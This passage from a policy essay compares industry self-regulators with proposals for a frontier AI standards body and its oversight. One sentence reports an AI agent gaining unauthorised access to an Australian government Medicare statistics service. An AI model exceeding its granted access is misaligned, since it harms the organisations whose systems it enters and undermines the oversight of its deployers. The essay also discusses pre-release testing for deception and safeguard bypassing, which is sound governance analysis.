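Like FINRA's appeals, the constitutional cases protect those being regulated better than they protect the public. People whom a dangerous model might harm have no comparable case against an SRO that set its threshold too high or decided not to punish a lab. A right to petition the agency and receive a reasoned answer by a fixed date could help them more than another layer of appeal for developers.

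The majority in *Slaughter* offers a democratic argument for presidential control. It quotes James Madison's hope that every officer would depend on the president, "and the President on the community". Voters then know whom to blame when officials use power badly. Presidential control gives an AI regulator a clearer connection to an election than FINRA has. But voters choose a president every four years on dozens of issues, and few will cast their vote over a biological-risk threshold. Countries whose constitutions allow independent regulators could instead use the legislative control that Scharpf describes to give an AI regulator a public mandate without letting one politician dismiss its leaders.

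## When self-regulators enforce their rules: theory, statistics and comparison

Courts can insist that a supervisor have power over an SRO, but they cannot make the supervisor use it. Economists have worked out how an unused power can still change an SRO's behaviour. The best statistics on self-regulation without a supervisor come from the chemical industry, whose scheme also punished nobody.

### Why an SRO left alone investigates too little

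DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, modelled an SRO that polices fraud by its members, who are brokers. A broker invests a customer's money and sees the result, but the customer cannot. A dishonest broker can therefore report a lower return than the investment earned and keep the difference. The SRO chooses how often to investigate and how heavily to punish. DeMarzo and colleagues assume that it aims to make its members as well off as possible.

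Suppose a broker can gain $180 by lying. If the SRO investigates 32 per cent of the poor results that brokers report, a liar gets away with it 68 per cent of the time, for an average gain of about $122. The penalty for getting caught would have to be at least $383 to cancel out that gain. If the SRO investigates 67 per cent of poor results, a penalty of $89 is enough.

But a penalty cannot exceed what the broker has. Where penalties alone cannot deter lying, customers must give the broker a reason to report honestly by promising him a success fee, a share of any good result he reports. The less often the SRO investigates, the bigger this fee has to be, so lax enforcement enriches the members even if none of them cheats.

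Van Koten and Ortmann (2014), in *Self-Regulatory Organizations Under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, assigned numbers to the model to test it in an experiment. In their main version, an investment returns 200 a quarter of the time and 20 otherwise, and a broker whom the SRO catches lying ends up with nothing. Brokers dislike risk, so they value money at its square root. If *p* is the chance of investigation, a broker stays honest when the square root of the fee is at least (1 – *p*) times the square root of 180. Customers pay for the investigations, and each has an alternative investment worth between 5 and 105.

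The fees, returns and shares of customers below follow from these assumptions. The last two columns give Van Koten and Ortmann's payoffs for brokers and customers as groups.

| Chance of investigation | Success fee needed | Customer's expected return | Customers who invest | Brokers' payoff | Customers' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 180 | 20 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
| 32% | 83 | 42 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
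| 67% | 20 | 55 | 50% | 11 | 13 |

Left alone, the SRO chooses an investigation rate of 32 per cent. If it never investigated, the fee would be so high that most customers would not invest. At 67 per cent, more customers would invest, but the fee would fall further than the brokers want.

### How a threat works without being used

The model can also include a government agency that wants to help customers. The agency sees how often the SRO investigates and can then investigate too, but each investigation costs it 40, compared with 10 for the SRO. If the SRO stays at 32 per cent, the agency adds another 32 per cent, and the brokers' payoff falls from 17 to 10. If the SRO raises its own rate to 67 per cent, the agency has no reason to act and the brokers get 11, so the SRO roughly doubles its investigations to keep the agency out.

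Van Koten and Ortmann ran an experiment in which people played the SRO and the agency, and report that the model's predictions held. In two of the experiment's eight versions, the SRO was expected to do better by keeping its rate low and letting the agency add to it. This may be a quirk of the design, because players could choose only between no, low and high rates. Van Koten and Ortmann also told players the payoffs in advance, so the experiment shows that people respond to such incentives, but not that real SROs face them.

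If the model is right, a supervisor that never intervenes may be either very effective or inattentive, and counting its interventions will not distinguish the two. It is more useful to ask how much the SRO investigates on its own, and whether the supervisor would find out if those investigations stopped. By that test, the SEC was inattentive during the Nasdaq scandal.

The agency in the model also cares only about customers, unlike many real agencies. *Allocating Law-Making Powers*, a theoretical paper on when governments delegate regulation, is more favourable to self-regulation. It concludes that inefficient government regulation is more common than inefficient self-regulation, and that the case for self-regulation grows stronger as politics becomes more polarised. The SEC's recent weakening of the PCAOB fits this concern about polarised politics.

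However, an SRO's investigations can make customers worse off. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007), in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*, found that investigations can crowd out reputational penalties, such as the business a broker loses when his results look suspicious. Brokers may prefer investigations to these penalties when customers would not.

The model also leaves out everyone who isn't a customer, such as people who live downwind of a chemical plant.

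### Responsible Care and the chemical plants

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In 1989 the industry's US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and dealings with the public, and made it a condition of membership.

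The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Chief executives signed an annual assessment of their own company's progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

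Responsible Care is a good test of a purely voluntary scheme because many chemical companies never joined, and federal law required both members and non-members to report their toxic emissions.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared the result with the level expected for a plant of its size and line of business. The firms that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their sector, and they then improved more slowly than non-members.

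The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. This method relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. King and Lenox are therefore more confident that the scheme did not speed up members' progress than that it slowed their progress.

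The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members kept improving at about the same rate as before. Without figures for non-members, the association could easily have claimed credit for the whole fall.

Firms with the hardest pollution problems may still have been the keenest to join. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the effect of joining from existing differences between firms that joined and firms that didn't. They used factors that made a firm more likely to belong but should not have affected the plant being studied, such as the characteristics of the firm's other plants. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might persuade its owner to join, which would bring the owner's Louisiana plant into the scheme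 without directly changing that plant's emissions.

Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership of Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to similar non-member plants. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so an increase of that size would cancel between three and four years of progress. However, an earlier version of the study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used 2,735 plants and found no significant effect on average. So the evidence that Responsible Care failed to cut pollution is stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

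It seems to have done much better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, examined 2,963 plants over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69 per cent reduction. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still save $180 million a year. They found a benefit with both methods, but its size is uncertain.

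The scheme's purpose may explain the contrast. King and Lenox argue that the industry organised to protect its reputation, whereas fishermen who agree on a catch limit are protecting the fish they live on. A scheme designed to restore public confidence would naturally concentrate on failures that make the news, such as explosions, rather than on steady emissions, which are mostly just recorded in a database.

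Success can also weaken the motive behind such a scheme, because firms that suffer less from a rival's accident have less reason to prevent one. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that one chemical firm's accident harmed other firms more after the industry's crisis, and less once the industry had its self-regulatory body.

### What outside certification added

From 2005 the association required members to have outside auditors certify them, and to renew the certificate every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare how emissions changed after the new rule at members' plants and at other chemical plants. It found no discernible effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*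 (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison across 1,136 facilities and found that certification had no significant effect on how likely or severe accidents were.

Certification may have had a small effect that the studies missed. But a 2013 draft of the emissions study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado suggests why it may have achieved little. Auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but the company did not have to reach any particular level of emissions. Peer review of accounting firms had much the same weakness. By 2002 government rules also covered 75 per cent of the scheme's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988, so certification may have had less left to improve.

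A voluntary scheme therefore needs more than an outside auditor to be effective. What the auditor measures and what happens to a firm that fails the audit matter at least as much.

### Which firms keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when companies that promise to police themselves do so. In a sample of US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, facilities were more likely to keep the promise when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a history of breaking the rules were significantly less likely to keep it.

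The finding about threats seems to conflict with DeMarzo and colleagues' model, in which an SRO behaves well because it fears the government. The two may be compatible, because making a promise is different from keeping it. A company under threat may promise whatever will end the threat, but it can't fool an inspector who keeps coming back. The agency in the model resembles that inspector, because it sees what the SRO does before deciding whether to step in. Short and Toffel also studied individual facilities, which may respond differently from an organisation that represents a whole industry.

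In a related study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution afterwards, and that regulators scrutinised them less. They found strong evidence of this among facilities with clean records and none among those with worse ones. Self-policing may save a regulator time with its more reliable firms, but the others still need inspectors, which is consistent with how Peach Bottom's managers behaved.

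### Six industries side by side

For auditors, the table covers the peer-review system that ended in 2002, because the profession does not run the PCAOB.

| | Who authorised it | Who has a voice | Who can overrule it | When a powerful member broke the rules | What the public sees | What triggered reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockbrokers: NASD, then FINRA | Congress | Brokers elect 7 of FINRA's 22 governors; investors elect none | The SEC, then the courts | The NASD ignored the pricing convention; FINRA fined Robinhood $26 million | Disciplinary cases and accounts | A study by two professors, then an SEC investigation |
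| Nuclear power: INPO | The utilities | Utility executives | Nobody, though the NRC can close plants | Private warnings failed at Peach Bottom, and the NRC closed it | Almost nothing | Three Mile Island |
| Power grid: NERC | The utilities, then Congress | Mostly electricity companies; anyone can comment | FERC, which cannot write standards itself | A $10 million fine for a utility the press named as Duke Energy | Draft standards, but not who broke security rules | The 2003 blackout |
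| Auditors: peer review | The profession | Audit firms; outside overseers depended on their money | Nobody in practice | Andersen passed its review weeks after Enron collapsed | A short, uninformative report | Enron and WorldCom |
| British press: IPSO | Publishers | Mainly publishers | Only a court | Repeated breaches at the *Telegraph* titles, but no fine | Rulings and complaint totals | Phone hacking |
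| Horse racing: HISA | Congress | Five independent directors and four from the industry | The FTC, then the courts | No clear test yet; its largest opponent sued | Death rates, but no list of the horses | An appeals court ruling |

### Scandal comes first

In five of the six industries, the main reform followed a disaster or an exposure. Experts had sometimes proposed the reform long before, as with binding standards for the grid. Jennifer Nash, in a chapter for the National Academies, similarly observed that trade associations imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public or government distrusted or thought inherently unsafe.

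A scandal creates an opportunity for reform, but someone has to act on it. Congress did after Enron, but British ministers, who had more to fear from newspapers than Congress had from accountants, never brought section 40 into force. Racing is the exception, because a court ruling prompted its reform.

### Supervisors who know enough to act

The cases fit the model's prediction about supervision fairly well, provided the supervisor is paying attention. NERC acted quickly on physical security, where FERC had ordered a standard, and slowly on cold weather, where FERC had not. IPSO has no supervisor to pre-empt and has never fined anyone. INPO has no supervisor either, but King and Lenox attribute much of its success to the NRC's backing, the small number of utilities and their lack of competition.

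The SEC had ample power over the NASD but lacked the information needed to use that power, or did not look for it. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" who can judge a firm's performance and have no stake in the result. Outsiders supplied the decisive facts in several of these cases: two finance professors in the Nasdaq case, contract engineers at Peach Bottom, and the *Guardian* on phone hacking.

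This is a practical argument for openness, separate from the public's right to know. The professors used price data, and the researchers on Responsible Care used emissions reports that the law made public. Nobody could do a similar study of INPO's grades, because they are not public.

### Shared risk and shared profit

Firms police one another more seriously when one firm's failure can ruin them all, as nuclear utilities feared, than when competitors can pick up the failed firm's clients, as Andersen's rivals did. Nasdaq's market makers also put plenty of pressure on one another, but they did it to protect a convention that made them money. The effect of peer pressure therefore depends on whether members share the harm from misconduct or the profit from it. When they share the profit, a close-knit industry may be worse than a divided one.

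The number of firms has a similarly mixed effect. King and Lenox draw on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups find it easier to cooperate because a few members may gain enough to carry the burden. INPO's president could gather all 26 chief executives in one room. The Big Five accounting firms were an even smaller group, but they gave each other clean reviews. A small group can cooperate to raise standards or to keep outsiders from interfering, so we can't tell which to expect from a dozen AI labs just because they are few.

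### Results that people can count

Horse deaths, blackouts and toxic emissions are easier to count than unfair newspaper stories or untrustworthy audits. Counts make it harder for an SRO to claim success without evidence and easier for a supervisor to notice failure. HISA's critics dispute its death rate down to individual horses, whereas IPSO and its critics can't agree on what rate of upheld complaints would be good.

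However, good figures do not guarantee action. FINRA's public register shows which brokers have a record of misconduct, yet many of them still find work. Figures also require a fair comparison, which is often missing. King and Lenox warn that they studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and that a similar study would be almost impossible in many others.

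### Why famous cases mislead

These six industries are not a random sample of self-regulation, because people write books and hold inquiries about bodies that failed spectacularly or that admirers hold up as a model, like INPO. An SRO that has worked quietly for decades attracts neither books nor inquiries, so the famous cases may make self-regulation look worse than it is. But other SROs may be failing without anyone having checked.

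The choice of cases also exaggerates the link between scandal and reform, because industries that had a scandal and changed nothing rarely become case studies in regulation. Five of the six examples are American, and several likely causes of success occur together. The bodies that Congress authorised also tend to have compulsory membership, a supervisor and the power to fine, so six cases are too few to show which of these features leads to success.

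The chemical studies avoid part of this problem by comparing members with non-members across thousands of plants. But as King and Lenox say of their own data, those plants are a single case, one scheme in one industry. The scheme had weak penalties and the industry had a reputation to repair, and a stricter scheme might have had different results. The finding that transfers best to other schemes is that the same companies, under the same codes, seem to have prevented accidents that would have made the news but not reduced pollution, which mostly got no news coverage.

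## The 2026 proposals for a frontier AI self-regulator

Frontier labs already have a voluntary association, as chemical companies did when they adopted Responsible Care. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised technical evaluations, benchmarks and a public library of solutions. The Forum's stated tasks are now to identify good practice and support standards, advance research, and share information, but it cannot make a lab run a test or delay a release.

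Between April and September 2026, five plans for a stronger body became public. Four would put it under some form of government oversight. The labs are pursuing the fifth, which includes no government oversight.

### Thomas's supervised SRO

Mark Thomas published the most detailed plan, in two articles. In April he proposed that Congress create a new agency that would recognise the Forum, which he called "already a proto-SRO", and have the final say over the Forum's rules. By July he had changed several parts of the design.

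Thomas's July test for membership covers any company with a model that took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic calculations) to train. He admits that this measures scale rather than capability, and wants the supervisor eventually to replace it with a capability test. That change may already be urgent, because most Claude models released in 2026 fell below the threshold, including some that advanced the frontier, as Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic would presumably still qualify through its other models, but a newcomer that trained a dangerous model below the threshold might not. The supervisor could add companies case by case, though Thomas has in mind mainly those that arrange their affairs to evade the rules.

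In April Thomas proposed giving every member a seat on the board. In July he preferred electing the industry governors, because a governor who needs other labs' votes is less able to push rules that suit only one lab. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. But each new independent would need the support of most industry governors as well as most of the sitting independents. Thomas thinks this would produce independents whom the labs respect, but it would also let the labs block anyone they expected to be tough on them.

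Only the board could remove a governor, and terms would last more than four years. Thomas wants this protection because the president can now dismiss the heads of almost any agency that could supervise the SRO. The same protection would make it hard for the public to remove a governor who favoured the labs.

In April, Thomas wanted to leave CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, as it was, but in July he proposed splitting it and building the new supervisor from the part that tests models before release. The supervisor could require the SRO to draft a rule by a deadline and, unlike FERC, write the rule itself if the draft was inadequate.

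The SRO's staff would examine a lab's work from the selection of training data to monitoring after release. Models, including those the lab used only internally, would have to pass safety tests. Labs would appoint safety officers, who could report new risks directly to the SRO's board and might need a licence from the SRO to sign off on a test. A licence could help an officer resist pressure from her employer to sign off quickly, since she would have her own professional standing to lose.

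The July plan leaves the SRO to impose lighter penalties, such as extra testing or stricter monitoring. The supervisor would handle most serious cases, including large fines and the suspension of a released model. Under the April proposal, the SRO could have suspended models itself. The July division of work is constitutionally safer and easier to justify to the public, because officials would impose the most serious penalties.

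Thomas expects labs to want their rivals scrutinised, since each rule burdens some labs more than others. But Nasdaq's market makers and the Big Five accounting firms were also rivals, and they tolerated one another's failings. His other safeguard is more convincing. The supervisor could punish the SRO for failing to enforce its rules, and could also act against labs directly.

The April plan funded the SRO by charging the labs fees. The July plan instead charges companies that sell computing power, and they would pass the cost on to everyone who uses it. Congress would set a minimum and a maximum rate. This arrangement would make it harder for a lab to withhold money from the SRO, as the accountants did from their Public Oversight Board. The industry would still have some financial influence, because Google and Microsoft both develop AI and sell computing power.

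The public could comment on proposed rules, and the rules might require labs to disclose their safety procedures. But neither proposal would require the SRO to publish its test results or explain why it decided not to punish a lab.

### Google's FARO

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adopted Thomas's basic idea in June and called it a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization (FARO). Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. Google considers a count of training operations a poor test of danger but would use 10²⁶ operations as a placeholder. Either the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology or the FARO would replace that with a test based on what a model can do, such as help with cyberattacks or give expert help in making biological weapons.

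The FARO's board would combine independent directors with industry representatives, but Google does not say in what proportions. The industry would fund the FARO, and the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department might supervise it. Google's list of precedents does little to clarify the design, because the organisations on it differ in structure and role. FINRA's members elect part of its board, while the PCAOB has no members and the SEC appoints its board. The list also includes the American Medical Association, although state boards, not the association, license American doctors.

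At first the FARO would rely on what Google calls procedural audits:

1. Each lab publishes its own safety framework, with risk thresholds, safeguards and plans for serious incidents.
2. Once a year an independent auditor checks whether the lab followed it. Google suggests that labs could hire these auditors themselves.
3. The auditor works from a standard, predefined set of documents.
4. The lab can respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finishes the report.
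5. The final report goes to the FARO in confidence.

Before releasing a substantially new model, the lab would also attest to the FARO that it had followed its framework. Once the FARO had adopted technical standards, auditors might test the models themselves. Google wants the FARO to "enforce" measures of safety but names no penalty, such as a fine or suspension, and describes no appeal process.

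These audits would test whether a lab keeps its promises, but not whether those promises are adequate. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from a group that campaigns on AI risk, found that labs were publishing fuller frameworks with "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. A lab with a vague framework could therefore pass more easily than a lab with a strict one. Outside certification under Responsible Care had a similar flaw.

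### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July, Demis Hassabis published a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, calling for a US standards body modelled on FINRA, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. He does not say which agency would supervise it. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board, but he does not say how many seats either group would have or who would choose them.

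A model would count as "Frontier-class" if it scored above set thresholds on benchmarks, which the body would choose and regularly update. Its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". Startups and universities with weaker models would be exempt. Benchmarks account for efficient training better than a count of training operations does, but using them this way gives the body control over its own membership. Thomas wants the supervisor to have that control, because existing members have an interest in where the thresholds are set.

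At first, labs would share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test for cyber and biological dangers, and could also look for deception or attempts to bypass safeguards. Labs would initially help design the tests, but eventually the body should write "held-out" tests, which labs do not see in advance and so cannot train a model to pass.

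Once the process had been shown to work, models would have to pass it before being deployed in the United States. Exclusion from the US market would be a heavy penalty, but Hassabis sets no date for the requirement and doesn't say who would decide that the process was ready. British publishers have shown that a voluntary arrangement can last a long time when the industry is content with it. According to Thomas, Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running by the end of the year.

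In the essay, Hassabis encourages labs to publish "model cards", which give technical details of each model, but he doesn't ask the body to publish its own findings. Under his proposal, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if necessary. This is a far larger power than testing models one at a time, and he does not explain what vote or public approval it would require.

### The Treasury plan

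Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a government plan. Thomas describes the plan, which White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing, as one for an independent regulator modelled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. Press accounts give no details of the regulator's membership criteria, board, funding, tests or penalties.

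*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution and two colleagues wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations, calls a frontier AI self-regulator a potentially reasonable answer to a real coordination problem. The SEC knows more than any other agency about supervising self-regulatory organisations, but Thomas points out that it lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The SEC also overlooked Nasdaq's pricing convention for years, even though it understood that market far better than it understands AI.

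### How the labs turned to SAFA

The federal plan stalled over the summer. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. A Chinese account of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), attributes the failure to opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The two explanations are compatible. The White House then reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) also reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the plan, and that Trump publicly dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

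The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three labs had started talking before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that they were working together. On 24 September The Information reported a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and a plan to proceed without government oversight.

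SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, and set qualifications for auditors. It would also turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards. 李 reports that the working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted SAFA to run additional ones. Two bodies could then end up testing the same models.

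Possible leaders included Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI until June. The labs had reportedly approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to the financial news site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). He could help the labs win government support, but hiring a former official would not make SAFA answerable to the government.

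The names under discussion for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. She would bring expertise, but METR might then need to meet qualifications set by a body its founder advised. The working group had not formally approached everyone on its list.

SAFA's powers are even less clear than its leadership. Stan noted in late September that nobody had set out how it would enforce its standards. The labs could give it the power by contract to fine or expel them, but it could not stop a lab from leaving. The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, there was no public sign that it had launched, appointed a chief executive or admitted other members.

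In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a looser arrangement in which labs individually adopt "common limits" on how capable their models become, based partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A lab would cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but pointed out that the text-prediction measure ignores later training, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Because each lab would make its commitment alone, the proposal is also closer to a company safety policy than to industry self-regulation.

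SAFA could still become a supervised SRO, as NERC did, though NERC became one only after almost four decades and a major blackout. If SAFA's founders write the first AI standards alone, a later supervisor will probably start from those standards.

### Which SRO features the plans keep

| Feature | Thomas, July | FARO | Hassabis | Treasury plan | SAFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory membership | Yes | Yes, for frontier developers | Voluntary review at first | Not reported | No legal compulsion |
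| Industry money | Levy on computing power | Yes | Mostly | Not reported | Not reported |
| Independent majority on the board | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not reported | Not reported |
| Government supervisor | New agency built from CAISI | Three departments suggested | Yes, but not named | SEC | None |
| Tests before release | Yes | Lab attests at first | Yes | Not reported | Supports outside testers |
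| Penalties | Yes, the heaviest mostly from the supervisor | None named | Exclusion from the US market, later | Not reported | Not set out |
| Appeal | Board, supervisor, court | Not stated | Not stated | Not reported | Not reported |

The labs' plans keep the features that industries usually like, such as private expertise and a part in writing the rules, but are much vaguer about penalties and appeals. Some gaps are natural in early proposals. However, penalties and a supervisor separated FINRA and NERC from the Frontier Model Forum, and SAFA has so far dropped the supervisor.

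### Public agencies and licensed auditors

Amodei has also called for a federal agency that could block the release of dangerous models. Such an agency would give the public more direct influence over the decision than an SRO would, because there would be no industry board between officials and the lab. Thomas doubts that Congress would give the agency an SRO's freedom over pay and rulemaking. But Congress could, and his doubt doesn't show that labs should vote on the rules.

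OpenAI wants to build on CAISI, where the government already has people who can test frontier models. CAISI would need much more stability and money for that role. Stanciuc (2026) reported in July, in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, that its director, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. Thomas's plan also depends on CAISI's testers, who would form the core of his supervisor. Strengthening CAISI is therefore worthwhile whether or not Congress creates an SRO.

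Australia has chosen a state regulator. In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government service that reports statistics on Medicare, the national health scheme. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* reports that the government responded in November by announcing a new AI safety regulator. Developers would have to assess risks, report incidents, accept outside evaluation and keep disclosing their safety frameworks. The regulator has no track record yet, but the plan shows that a government can set the duties first and use private evaluators without giving developers a vote.

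California's Senate Bill 813 proposes something between an agency and an SRO. A state commission would set standards and license "independent verification organisations", private bodies that check AI companies. A company that passed could receive some protection from lawsuits. Thomas, writing in April while the bill was still pending, objected that companies could decline to take part and that the commission would lack inside knowledge because labs would have no direct role in setting standards.

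The bill's voluntary membership is a serious weakness, since the labs that most need checking might not join. Leaving labs out of the final decision is less of a problem, because a commission can learn from engineers through hearings, secondments and advisory committees. Thomas himself wants labs to second staff to the committees that draft his SRO's rules.

Thomas finds similar faults in two academic proposals. Under "regulatory markets", the government would organise an expert group to set required results and license the auditors who approve each model. He argues that the group would have to repeat the auditors' tests to know whether the auditors were honest. Under "private governance", companies could join one of several competing private bodies and gain protection from lawsuits. If one member's safety lapse led the government to decertify its body, every other member would lose protection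 too. Shared risk of this kind made nuclear utilities watch one another, but a body with only two or three members would produce little peer pressure.

### Who gets to write the rules

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them and whose interests they would protect.

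Gomez competes with these labs, so he has his own reasons to resist their rules, but his complaint exposes a problem that Thomas's reply about compliance costs doesn't address. A rule can harm a competitor even if it costs little to follow, for example by requiring a kind of test that one company's product does badly on. Three founders who also choose the benchmarks could do this unintentionally, by treating their own practices as normal.

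Under Thomas's plan, foreign developers would have to follow the SRO's rules without votes or board seats. This would apply to Cohere, a Canadian company, if it built a frontier model and sold it in the United States. Thomas defends the exclusion by pointing out that foreign companies already list on US stock exchanges under rules they did not write. He also argues that Congress would not let a Chinese firm vote on American safety rules or take part in secret tests. Secrecy is a good reason to keep some foreign staff out of the tests, but a much weaker reason to deny a Canadian company any say over ordinary standards.

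Excluding foreigners would also make it harder to apply the rules abroad. Google hopes that other countries will automatically accept models the FARO has verified. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to hesitate to let an American body with industry funding set international standards. NERC eases this problem in Canada by letting Canadian utilities vote.

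The Council's article also compares labs that fund their own evaluators to the companies that paid credit-rating agencies to rate their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that only neutral, non-industry money pay for defining what counts as safe, though companies could still fund shared testing equipment. This would protect the most political part of the work, but the money would have to come from taxpayers or donors, who could withdraw it. A compulsory industry levy set by Congress might be steadier, but it would not meet the article's standard of neutrality.

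Having only a handful of members would also concentrate power inside the SRO. Thomas's elected seats would help a little, because no lab would be guaranteed one. But if a dozen labs elect the industry governors, the few largest could still form a bloc, especially where some companies own shares in others. Independent governors and a supervisor who can write rules would be better protection. SAFA has no supervisor, and nobody has announced who would sit on its board.

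### Antitrust and open weights

SAFA also faces a problem under antitrust law. Courts may treat an agreement between rivals on when to release products as a restraint on competition, even if the companies sincerely want more safety. Shared test methods are less risky than a shared decision to delay, because they leave each lab free to release what it likes. The labs could therefore stay within the law by limiting SAFA to weak functions.

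Thomas suggests using the Defense Production Act until Congress exempts cooperation on safety from antitrust law. Under the Act, the president can sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies and protect them from antitrust claims. The labs could then submit testing guidelines to CAISI for approval, and the government could choose to buy AI only from companies that followed them. This would involve a public official earlier than SAFA's plan does. But the president could end the arrangement, and labs that sold little to the government could ignore it.

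李 reports that SAFA's first evaluations would probably not cover Meta or many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, although SAFA might include them later if their models reached its thresholds. Some people in the industry fear that these developers would then have to meet standards they had no part in writing. Leaving them out permanently would avoid that unfairness but could leave equally dangerous models unchecked.

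Hassabis would put open-source representatives on the board. Thomas would instead have the supervisor regulate companies that offer open-weight models to US customers. The supervisor would keep a register of approved models and test them at public expense. Companies would have to declare, under threat of a penalty, that they had not weakened a model's safeguards. A public official would probably judge a small developer more fairly than a board that includes its largest competitors.

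A register cannot stop someone from downloading a model and running it at home. Thomas concedes that regulation will reach businesses better than individuals, but argues that businesses account for most use and much of the risk. That is plausible for ordinary accidents but less reassuring about deliberate misuse, because a person who wants to make a pathogen has no reason to use an approved service.

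### Confidential audits

A regulator could not responsibly publish everything it found. Google has good reasons for keeping audit reports confidential, since the reports could show criminals how to attack a lab and reveal trade secrets to rivals. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that a body with early access to every lab's models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies.

But under Google's plan the public might learn nothing from an audit, not even whether the lab had passed. A recent METR review shows how much of the useful evidence a lab may want to withhold. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access but kept the right to remove non-public information from the report. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers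 move faster.

METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers cannot check METR's reasoning from these disclosures, but they can tell where to be cautious. For every audit, an SRO could likewise publish at least the result, the auditor's name and a description of what the lab withheld, while the supervisor could see the rest.

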